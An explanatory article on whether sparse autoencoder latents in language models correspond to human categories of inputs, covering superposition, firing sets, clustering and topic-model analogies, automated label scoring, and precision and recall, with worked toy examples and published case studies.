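# Whether interpretability features correspond to categories of inputs

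## What features, categories and partitions are

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its most widely used tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of learned components. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a component and name it after what they have in common, for example "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script". A component with a sensible name that sounds like a category might still pick out only part of that category, or measure how much of something is present.

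### Activations and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation. Many vision models do the same for small patches of an image. The model moves information between tokens, so the activation at the word "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about money.

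An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Much of the field assumes that a network represents a property as a direction in that space, and that the more strongly the property is present, the further the activation lies along that direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this "linear representation hypothesis" as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples.

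Real networks mostly don't give each property its own neuron (its own entry in the vector), although that would be the simplest arrangement. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than its activations have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite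 directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because a feature that is on now looks like its neighbours being slightly on. But rare features are seldom on at the same time, and interference can be small in high dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

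For large language models this is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in networks trained so that superposition could not occur. They explain this with an example in which one neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower even though A and B may have nothing in common, so training can favour a neuron that fires on a useful but arbitrary grouping.

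### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock, it should be possible to work out the stock from enough activations. This is the problem of dictionary learning, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a comparatively cheap way of attacking it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. Their SAE takes an activation $x$ with $D$ numbers and first computes a strength for each of $F$ learned units:

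$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of encoder weights for unit $i$. The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, the bias $b_i$ shifts the total up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A strength is therefore never negative. The SAE then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

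The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of unit $i$, and $b^{dec}$ is a constant offset, the same for every input. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make this loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength in use, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for that sparsity. Multiplying each strength by the length $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, which would leave the reconstruction the same and no sparser. The penalty uses strengths because the more natural choice, the number of units that are on, has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent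 (the step-by-step adjustment of weights) can't minimise it.

A toy case with $D = 2$ and $F = 3$ shows the arithmetic. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder weights are the same numbers. Each encoder bias is −0.1, and the offset is zero. Suppose the activation at the last token of "Is the roast chicken still hot?" is $x$ = (0.9, 0.5).

- The first unit has strength 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
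- The third scores −0.54 − 0.40 − 0.1 = −1.04, which ReLU turns into 0.
- The reconstruction is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). It misses by 0.1 in each coordinate, for a squared error of 0.02.
- With $\lambda$ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.06, and the loss is 0.08.

If the first unit is usually active for birds and the second for warm food, the SAE has rewritten the activation as a large amount of "bird" plus some "warm food". The SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, so any meaning its units have is a by-product.

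The real SAEs were much larger, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were on for a given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent of it may lie outside the sum. In the largest SAE, roughly 65 percent of the units never came on over a sample of 10 million tokens, so those units don't separate any tokens in that sample from the others.

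### Two meanings of "feature"

Templeton and colleagues use "features" both for the units of the SAE and for the meaningful concepts that the language model itself represents. This double use occurs throughout the literature and makes claims ambiguous. "The model has a feature for birds" can mean that training an SAE produced a unit that activates for birds, or that the model represents birds. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because an SAE is trained only on activations. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that its units could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that are irrelevant to how the network functions, so they separately tested the units' effects on the model's output.

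*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between the concepts a network encodes and the latents an SAE learns. A latent is one learned unit, with an encoder that sets its strength on each input and a decoder direction that it adds to the SAE's reconstruction. "Feature" can then refer to a property of the model's own representations or behaviour, which may be captured by one latent, several together, or none.

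Features in this second sense are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "A property humans understand" is too strict, because a protein-folding network might find a chemical structure that chemists don't yet recognise. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that this was slightly circular. Later work has not settled the definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the competing uses of the term to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

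### How a latent gets its name

Nobody can study millions of latents by hand, so researchers usually look at the inputs on which a latent is strongest. Templeton and colleagues, for example, illustrated each latent with examples from its top 20 texts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an automated version. A language model receives texts on which the latent is strong and texts on which it is weak, and generates a description of the concept the strong ones share. A language model then labels further texts for the presence of that concept, and the description is scored by how well the labels agree with the latent's actual strengths. They define an "interpretable feature" as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, so the definition already includes a claim about categories.

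Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such names are based entirely on activations and give no information about what the latent does to the model's output.

They can also mislead about the activations, because the strongest examples are a small and unrepresentative sample of a latent's firing set. The firing set is all the inputs on which the latent's strength is above zero or above some stated threshold. In the toy SAE, the first latent's firing set contains every activation whose first number exceeds 0.1, including those only just above it. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge latent whose strongest firings are essentially all references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They suggest that strength might reflect the model's confidence or how central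 an example is, or that the weak firings might be interference or a failing of the SAE. They aren't too worried about the faintest firings, since large ones affect the output most. That is a fair argument for ignoring the faintest firings, but the latent's name then needs to include a threshold.

### Kinds of grouping

A category here is a division of inputs into members and non-members by a rule or a resemblance. The inputs are texts or images, so the category "Golden Gate Bridge" contains the passages that mention the bridge, although the bridge itself is a single object.

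| Sentence | Final mark | Mentions a bird | Mentions food or drink | Stated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is singing in the garden. | full stop | yes | no | none |
| Did the penguin eat the fish? | question mark | yes | yes | none |
| The soup is lukewarm. | full stop | no | yes | low |
| Is the roast chicken still hot? | question mark | arguably | yes | higher |
| The coffee is scalding! | exclamation mark | no | yes | highest |
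| The bus is late. | full stop | no | no | none |

Sorting sentences by their final punctuation mark gives a partition, because each one goes in exactly one group. Clustering methods, which group inputs by how close their vectors are, also commonly produce partitions.

"Mentions a bird" and "mentions food or drink" are overlapping categories because the penguin sentence belongs to both. The bus sentence belongs to neither. Much of what a language model has to represent overlaps in the same way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" at once.

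Temperature is a graded scale. The soup, the chicken and the coffee can be ordered on it from coolest to hottest, but the scale has no members until somebody picks a cut-off. Different cut-offs give different categories, such as "too hot to drink" and "warm enough to serve".

### What makes something a member

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what a category is, and the same latent can correspond to a category under one theory but not under another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the classical view, in which a concept has conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) uses the stock example of a bachelor, who is an unmarried man. "Ends in a question mark" and "is in Arabic script" fit this view. "Mentions a bird" is harder to fit,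 because it is unclear whether a text about roast chicken counts.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people categorise by prototype, a set of properties that members typically have. A penguin has enough of the typical properties of birds to count as one, but it is atypical, and people categorise atypical members more slowly and less accurately. On the exemplar view, people store particular examples and compare new cases with them, without using a summary of the category. They would count "The parrot wants a biscuit" as a bird sentence because it resembles sentences they remember about robins and penguins. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers came to accept that prototypes, exemplars and background theories all play a role, even for the same subject matter.

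Suppose a latent fires strongly on a robin, less on a penguin and faintly on a roast chicken. Under a strict rule for what counts as a bird, the faint firing is either correct or a mistake, and the rule doesn't explain the differences in strength. A bird latent should produce this whole pattern if membership is instead a matter of how closely something resembles a typical bird. Anyone who names the latent "birds" has to say which standard they mean before others can check the name.

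### The question, stated exactly

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a human concept as a set of inputs and identifies a latent with the set of inputs on which it fires. Interpreting the latent then means matching one set to the other. The mismatch is the share of inputs that fall in exactly one of the two sets. It combines two kinds of error, concept members on which the latent doesn't fire and non-members on which it does, which precision and recall measure separately.

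If any set of inputs is a concept, then every firing set is one too, however strange its contents. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and conclude that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. They have a point, since a network may well sort its inputs into kinds that nobody has named. But "this latent tracks a category" then becomes true of every latent, because every latent tracks its own firing set. The claim is informative only if somebody can state the category without mentioning the latent, so that the latent's firing could fail to match it. People can likewise misapply a concept, for example by calling a pain in a muscle "arthritis". A drawback is that a real but nameless kind fails this test until someone finds a description, or at least a measure of resemblance, for it.

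Ronge and colleagues adopt a two-part condition from Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. A list of activating texts can't show whether the second requirement is met, so under this condition, matching those texts to a category isn't enough to establish that a feature represents it.

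The question about any given latent is whether the inputs it fires on make up a category that can be described without referring to the latent, and whether the model treats those inputs as one kind.

Suppose a researcher has named a latent "birds" after seeing the robin sentence and others like it near the top of its list. The latent may also fire on sentences that aren't about birds, such as the one about the late bus. It may cover a narrower category, such as songbirds, while another latent covers penguins. Its strength may follow a quantity, such as how many animals the text mentions, in which case "birds" describes only one range of that quantity. Or the latent may fire on exactly the bird sentences even though the model doesn't use them as a group, in which case the division belongs to the data or the SAE.

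## How a sum of features divides inputs into overlapping sets

A latent in a sparse autoencoder fires when its score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is above zero. Its firing set is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In the toy SAE, the activation (0.9, 0.5), from "Is the roast chicken still hot?", turned on both the "bird" latent and the "warm food" latent, so it is in both firing sets. Because an input can activate several latents, the firing sets overlap and don't form a partition.

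*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the shapes of the firing sets for other kinds of SAE. A JumpReLU SAE sets every score below a learned threshold to zero, so its firing sets are still half-spaces. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores, and its firing set is a union of pyramid-shaped regions. The shape of a latent's firing set limits which categories it can match. If the activations for cold, lukewarm and hot things lie in that order along a line, no ReLU latent fires on exactly the lukewarm ones, because a flat boundary can cut the line only once.

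### The partition an SAE does define

Sorting inputs by their complete list of active latents does give a partition, because every input has exactly one such list. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) analyses the resulting cells. The SAE applies one linear formula to all activations within a cell, and a different formula in each cell. With $F$ latents that can each be on or off, there are up to $2^F$ cells. A TopK SAE has one possible cell for each choice of K latents out of $F$.

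The toy SAE has three latents and so eight possible lists. Seven of them occur, since no activation can turn on all three latents at once. Realistic sizes are another matter. With 16,384 latents, taken only two at a time, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{16384}{2} = \frac{16384 \times 16383}{2} = 134{,}209{,}536.$$

Choosing three latents at a time gives about 733 billion cells, and choosing 60 at a time gives a number of cells with 171 digits. Geometry rules out some of these cells, and most of the others will never contain any text. Even with two latents at a time, a sample of 10 million tokens could occupy at most 7.5 percent of the cells.

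These cells are too fine to be kinds of input. A kind should group inputs together, but this partition puts almost every input in its own cell. Two sentences about robins fall into different cells if a single latent is weakly active on one and inactive on the other.

A looser rule groups inputs that have mostly the same active latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tries this on 30,000 snippets from The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each token in one snippet, the method counts the active latents it shares with the best-matching token in another snippet, and averages these counts in both directions. Each group contains every snippet that scores above a threshold against a chosen seed, so groups can overlap. One group, which the paper describes as political conferences, includes a United Nations summit in New York and a NATO summit in Brussels. It also includes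 a cosmetics-industry event in New York and researchers at a New York cancer centre, so "New York" describes part of the group about as well.

The same paper compares active sets with everyday categories, using word lists and typicality ratings from classic psychology studies. It puts each word into the sentence "This is a [word]." and measures how much the active sets of two words overlap. Clustering words by this overlap recovered some of the human categories, but its best score was lower than the best from the model's ordinary word vectors, and the same was true in many of the settings tested. Overlap with the category word, such as "bird", had almost no relation to how typical people find each member. A latent may still track birds, but counting shared latents isn't a good way to identify birds or judge how typical each one is.

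### One active latent gives k-means

The cells also connect SAEs to k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places $k$ points called centroids among the data and assigns each data point to the nearest one, so as to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centroids. Expanding the squared distance from an activation $x$ to a centroid $\mu_i$ gives

$$\|x - \mu_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,\mu_i \cdot x + \|\mu_i\|^2.$$

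The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of $\mu_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_i\|^2$. This is an encoder score with weights $\mu_i$ and bias $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_i\|^2$. If only the highest-scoring latent fires, with its strength fixed at 1 and $\mu_i$ as its decoder direction, then the reconstruction is the centroid itself, and without a sparsity penalty the SAE loss is exactly the k-means objective. Budd and colleagues say that an SAE generalises k-means in this sense.

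With k-means centroids at (1, 0) for birds and (0, 1) for warm food, the roast chicken's activation of (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.4 for birds and 0 for warm food. K-means therefore assigns it to birds and reconstructs it as (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.26. The SAE can use both latents and vary their strengths, and its error was 0.02. The overlap comes from allowing several latents at once, because varying the strength alone would still leave one latent per input and therefore a partition.

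Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate method of this family clusters the data and then gives each cluster private directions, chosen to follow the variation inside that cluster. In a small demonstration on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters, TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means and a higher one than k-means with one private direction per cluster. Private directions are hard to interpret because direction 3 in one cluster is unrelated to direction 3 in another. An SAE is somewhat less accurate because it uses the same directions for all inputs, but a latent can stand for "red" across many different kinds of text only if the directions are shared.

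### Inputs as mixtures of themes

Another comparison is with topic models, which describe each document in a collection as a mixture of topics. In the best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation, every document has its own proportions of topics, and each word comes from one topic drawn in those proportions. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, replace the words with vectors. The embedding of a text or image (a vector that represents the whole of it) is then a sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one topic, plus random noise.

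They assume that the contributions are numerous and small, that all contributions from one topic point the same way, and that the topics' total strengths are independent once the document's proportions are fixed. The most probable strengths $a_k$ for an embedding $D$ are then the ones that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and a larger $\beta$ makes large total strengths less probable. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$, for decoder directions of length 1. Dividing each strength by the total gives the proportions. The chicken sentence, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, is two-thirds "bird" and one-third "warm food".

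The derivation treats every mixture of topics as equally likely beforehand, although soup goes with warmth much more often than with motorways. It also replaces the mixture an input actually received with the document's underlying proportions, which is accurate only when a parameter $\kappa$ is large, and then sets $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the usual penalty. It therefore shows a close formal resemblance but doesn't prove that trained SAEs recover real topics. The practical evidence is better. Girrbach and Akata merged SAE latents into topics and found them more coherent than those of strong competing methods, on both text and images. But they had to cluster the latents with k-means to get a readable number of topics, so someone still has to choose that number.

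### Nineteen latents or 200 cells

Suppose each occurrence of a colour word in a text names one of 10 colours, is in one of 5 languages and plays one of 4 grammatical roles (subject, object, modifier or predicate). If its activation is the sum of a colour direction, a language direction and a role direction, an SAE can describe every occurrence with 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 latents, three of them on at a time. A method that puts each occurrence in exactly one group needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 groups to keep the same distinctions. A fourth property with three values would raise the totals to 22 latents and 600 groups.

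The additive description still divides inputs into the 200 cells, although the SAE contains no explicit list of them. There are 969 ways to choose three latents out of 19, and the 200 that contain one colour, one language and one role are the cells of the active-set partition.

| Question | 19 additive latents | 200 exclusive cells |
|---|---|---|
| Which occurrences are red? | one firing set | 20 cells put together |
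| Which are red, French and a subject? | the overlap of three firing sets | one cell |
| What differs between "red" and "blue" in the same sentence? | one latent goes off and another comes on | the input is in a different cell |
| How many of 10,000 evenly spread examples does each unit cover? | 1,000 to 2,500 | 50 |

Exclusive cells are better at representing combinations that aren't the sum of their parts. The German word "blau" can mean blue or drunk. If the activation at "blau" contains something that neither "blue" nor "German" contributes elsewhere, 19 additive latents leave an error there, and the SAE needs another latent to remove it. A clustering only has to move the centroid of the cell containing "blau". Methods such as Exemplar Partitioning, which group activations into regions, have this advantage, but they treat red in French and red in German as two separate groups with no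 stated connection.

An SAE with spare latents won't necessarily find the 19. Suppose the three directions are perpendicular, of length 1, and each is present at strength 1. Using three latents gives a sparsity penalty of 3λ. The sum of the directions has length √3, so a single latent pointing along it can reconstruct the same activation at strength √3, with a penalty of about 1.73λ. A dictionary with 200 latents can therefore reach a lower loss by giving every combination its own latent, which replaces the additive description with the exclusive one. No SAE has enough latents for every possible combination, but it can still reduce the penalty by merging features that often occur together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list merging concepts that occur together as a known failure of SAEs.

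### Latents with a sign

The number of latents also depends on the rule that strengths can't be negative. Under this rule, an SAE needs two latents for an axis with two opposite ends, such as male and female. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) remove this constraint in *AbsTopK*. Their SAE keeps the K scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In pairs of sentences that differ only in "man" or "woman", one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better reconstruction and interpretability than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in tests on four language models.

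Zhu and colleagues regard the pair of one-sided latents as fragments of a single concept. They have a point, because you can't tell from their firing sets that the two latents are opposites. The sets for "male" and "female" rarely overlap, but the same is true of the sets for "red" and "blue". The signed latent is less convenient for finding categories, though. It is nonzero on sentences about men and on sentences about women, so its firing set is roughly "mentions somebody's gender", and only the sign separates the two groups. It is zero on a text about a bridge, which belongs to neither group. A signed latent thus needs two thresholds and two names to define the categories that a pair of one-sided latents gives directly.

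### A direction and its firing set are independent

So far each latent has had one name for two things, the set of inputs on which it fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. An SAE learns these separately, from the encoder weights $w_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that neither fixes the other. They measure the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, and the similarity of two latents' strengths, $u$ and $v$, by

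$$\rho = \frac{\overline{uv}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}\;\overline{v^2}}},$$

where a bar marks an average over inputs. This is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. The proof consists of two small constructions.

- *Same direction, never together.* Every activation is $z g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $z$ is a positive amount that varies between inputs. Latents A and B both have decoder direction $g$. A fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and B fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is above 2. Exactly one of them is on for any input, and the reconstruction is always $z g$. The cosine is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.
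- *Perpendicular directions, always together.* Every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Latent C adds $z g_1$ and latent D adds $z g_2$. The reconstruction is again perfect, but the cosine is 0 and $\rho$ is 1.

A ReLU encoder couldn't produce A's firing pattern from $z$ alone, because a ReLU strength can't rise with $z$ and then drop to zero. But a ReLU encoder can do something similar with colours and languages. Let $r$ be 1 if a word is red and 0 if not, let $y$ be 1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose the activation holds $r$ and $y$ along two perpendicular directions. A latent with strength ReLU($r + y − 1$) fires only on red words in English, and one with strength ReLU($r − y − 1$) fires only on red words in French. Both can use the "red" direction as their decoder direction, and together they then add exactly what a single "red" latent would add.

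This doesn't increase the loss. Only one of the two latents is on at a time, so together they give the same reconstruction and penalty as a single latent. C and D are less stable. Merging them into one latent would lower the penalty from 2λz to about 1.41λz, so training favors the merge.

Based on their top texts, the red latents would be named "red in English" and "red in French". These names correctly describe the firing sets but misdescribe the latents' shared direction, which has nothing to do with language. Amplifying the "red in French" latent to get French text would only add more red. C and D have identical top texts, so they would get the same name even though they add different vectors. A name taken from inputs therefore describes the firing set, and any claim about the direction needs separate evidence.

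Comparing directions also doesn't show whether two latents have the same effect, although researchers often match latents from different SAEs or training runs this way. Suvorikova and colleagues give an idealised example in which two decoder directions share a large component and differ by a small one, so their cosine can be 0.98. If the rest of the network ignores the shared component, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

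### Changing one property at a time

If real latents worked like the 19 in the colour example, changing one property of an input would switch only the latents for that property. Adding a property would only add latents, so every latent active for "shovel" would stay active for "yellow shovel". *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this on 200 nouns, each with up to five compatible adjectives. It inserts "shovel", then "yellow shovel" and so on into a fixed sentence beginning "This is a", and records which latents are active at the noun.

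Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the noun's original latents turned off when adjectives were added, and the share rose with each addition. The broad pattern held for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and for several kinds of SAE. ReLU SAEs can in principle keep all the original latents, but TopK SAEs can't, because they keep a fixed number active and a new one must displace an old one. On artificial activations built as sums of known, independent directions, ReLU SAEs mostly kept the expected latents, with agreement scores between 0.8 and 1 in a small version of the test. Either real activations aren't such simple sums, or the SAEs trained on them aren't recovering the parts.

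The paper also examines what happened to the lost latents in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of them had been active earlier in the computation, but the share was lower in the early and late layers. At the noun, about 80 percent of these previously active latents had scores near zero, and only a few had strongly negative scores. So the adjective mostly removed whatever had been activating them rather than opposing it. Interference between directions seems too small to explain the whole loss. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, isn't a full explanation either, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern.

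The result is strong evidence against treating the set of active latents as a simple list of the input's properties, but weaker evidence against individual latents tracking properties. Besides changing the colour, adding "yellow" separates the noun from "a", so a latent that tracks nouns directly after an article should turn off. Counting latents also gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strongly active one.

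Grammatical categories look more stable. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) starts with minimal sentences, such as a pronoun, auxiliary verb, determiner and noun, then adds an adjective or adverb, and then punctuation. For each part of speech, it measures the percentage of associated latents that are active. The distributions of these percentages largely overlapped across the three versions for most parts of speech, and shifted only slightly for verbs. This is compatible with the shovel result, because the measurement covers only latents already associated with a part of speech, and the percentage can stay the same while the individual latents change.

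Klotz and colleagues ran an image version of the test. They built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one labelled attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped. They first matched each attribute to a small group of latents, chosen so that at least one fires on roughly the images that have the attribute. The group counts as on if any member fires, so adding or removing the attribute should turn it on or off. In SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the change. Part of the better matching is due to chance, since a larger dictionary has more latents that might happen to fit a label, and the researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

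Their example of a striped belly also shows why it is difficult to build categories from overlapping sets. They suggest that one latent might respond to stripes and another to bellies. If the group counts as on when either latent fires, it includes every visible belly and every striped wing. Requiring both to fire comes closer, but the overlap still includes birds with striped wings and plain bellies.

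## Whether a feature fires on all and only the members of a category

Researchers can't tell from a latent's strongest firings how often it fires on non-members of its category or fails to fire on members, so they have to measure both errors on other text.

### How a label gets its score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs, in part by scoring automated descriptions of their latents. A language model describes a latent, and a judge, also a language model, uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

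*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure as having the model write its description from 15 short windows of text. Ten contain the latent's strongest firings, and the other five are drawn from its remaining firings, with stronger ones more likely to be picked. The 14 test windows are two more with the strongest firings, two more drawn from the remaining firings in the same weighted way, and 10 chosen at random. A window counts as activating if the latent exceeds 1 percent of its maximum strength anywhere in it.

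This mix of windows makes it easy for a label to score well. A rare latent will usually fire in none of the random windows, so a judge that always answers "none" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71 percent. A description that fits only the peaks can get 12 right, or 86 percent, while missing both weaker firings.

Missed members hardly affect the score, because they could appear only in the random windows, which rarely contain any members. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to the category. Even if each window is 128 tokens long, 10 of them contain only 0.128 members on average. If the latent misses a tenth of all members, at most about one test in 80 will include a missed one.

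Researchers call this kind of scoring detection. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes an alternative called fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether a highlighted token in a text activates the latent. A description then has to fit the right token as well as the right text. The paper also proposes scoring latents without descriptions, because choices made in writing them affect the score. One of its methods, intruder detection, involves finding the odd one out in a set of examples. This can show that the inputs a latent fires on resemble one another, but not that it fires on all similar inputs.

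Sampling examples across the full range of activation strengths helps account for weak firings. *DECODE* (2026), which studies why automated labels fail, sorts each latent's firings into four bands of strength and takes five examples from each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions written from examples across the whole range scored significantly better than those written from the top examples alone. The same paper also scored an SAE with random weights, which got 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, where guessing gets 0.5. So a high score does require some regularity in what a latent fires on. But the non-activating examples in tests like these are usually random text, so the tests don't solve the problem of category members on which the latent fails to fire.

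### Precision, recall and rare categories

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall on members of the category. Recall is the share of members on which the latent fires. If a fraction $\pi$ of all tokens are members, and the latent fires on a fraction $r$ of members and a fraction $q$ of non-members, then its recall is $r$ and

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

When a category is rare, a latent can fire on very few non-members and still have low precision. If 100 of 1,000,000 tokens are members, a latent that fires on 90 percent of members and 0.01 percent of non-members will fire on 90 members and about 100 non-members (0.0001 × 999,900). Its precision is then 90/190, or about 47 percent.

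The cause is the base rate, or how common the category is. With 1,000 members in the same million tokens, the latent's precision would be about 90 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, it would be 99.99 percent. Precision therefore depends on both the latent and the text it is tested on, and precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision on ordinary text.

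Raising the threshold, so that only stronger firings count, raises precision but lowers recall. The table continues the example with invented firing strengths. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common way to combine them and is low if either one is low.

| Firings count if strength is above | Members caught | Non-members caught | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
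| 0 | 90 | 100 | 47% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 73% | 80% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 92% | 60% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. It usually raises precision, but not always, because some of the wrong firings may be as strong as the right ones.

This latent's top 20 examples, in the bottom row of the table, are all members of the category. Someone who sees only those examples can't tell that the latent fires mostly on non-members, or that it doesn't fire on 10 of the members, since the list would be the same if it missed 80.

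### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

The early case studies examined false firings more closely than missed members. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which a computer can identify because the script occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic script made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fired. The share was 25 percent among the faintest firings and 98 percent among those above a strength of 5. The label "Arabic script" therefore describes the strong firings almost exactly but the faintest ones poorly.

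In random examples, the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. In those cases, the latent typically fired only on the second token, and a different latent fired on the first.

The paper does not report recall separately. It reports a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's strength and the script score over 40 million tokens, which reflects both false positives and missed tokens. If both quantities were binary, the correlation for a rare category would be close to the square root of precision times recall. A precision of 81 percent would then imply a recall of about 68 percent. This is only a rough estimate because the latent's strengths are graded, but it suggests that the latent may miss many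 tokens in the script.

A computer check can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues tested another latent, which fires on DNA sequences (long strings of the letters A, C, G and T). Their check missed sequences containing spaces, punctuation or missing letters, so it wrongly counted the latent's firing on them as mistakes.

Most categories have no such check. Bricken and colleagues gave text about fantasy games as an example, and acknowledged picking latents that were easy to analyse. The following year, Templeton and colleagues replaced the computer check with a language model. For about 1,000 firings of each of four latents, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the latent's description. It rated the text highly consistent with the description for all strong firings, but the ratings fell as the firings got weaker. A latent for transit infrastructure, for example, fired weakly on instructions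 about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

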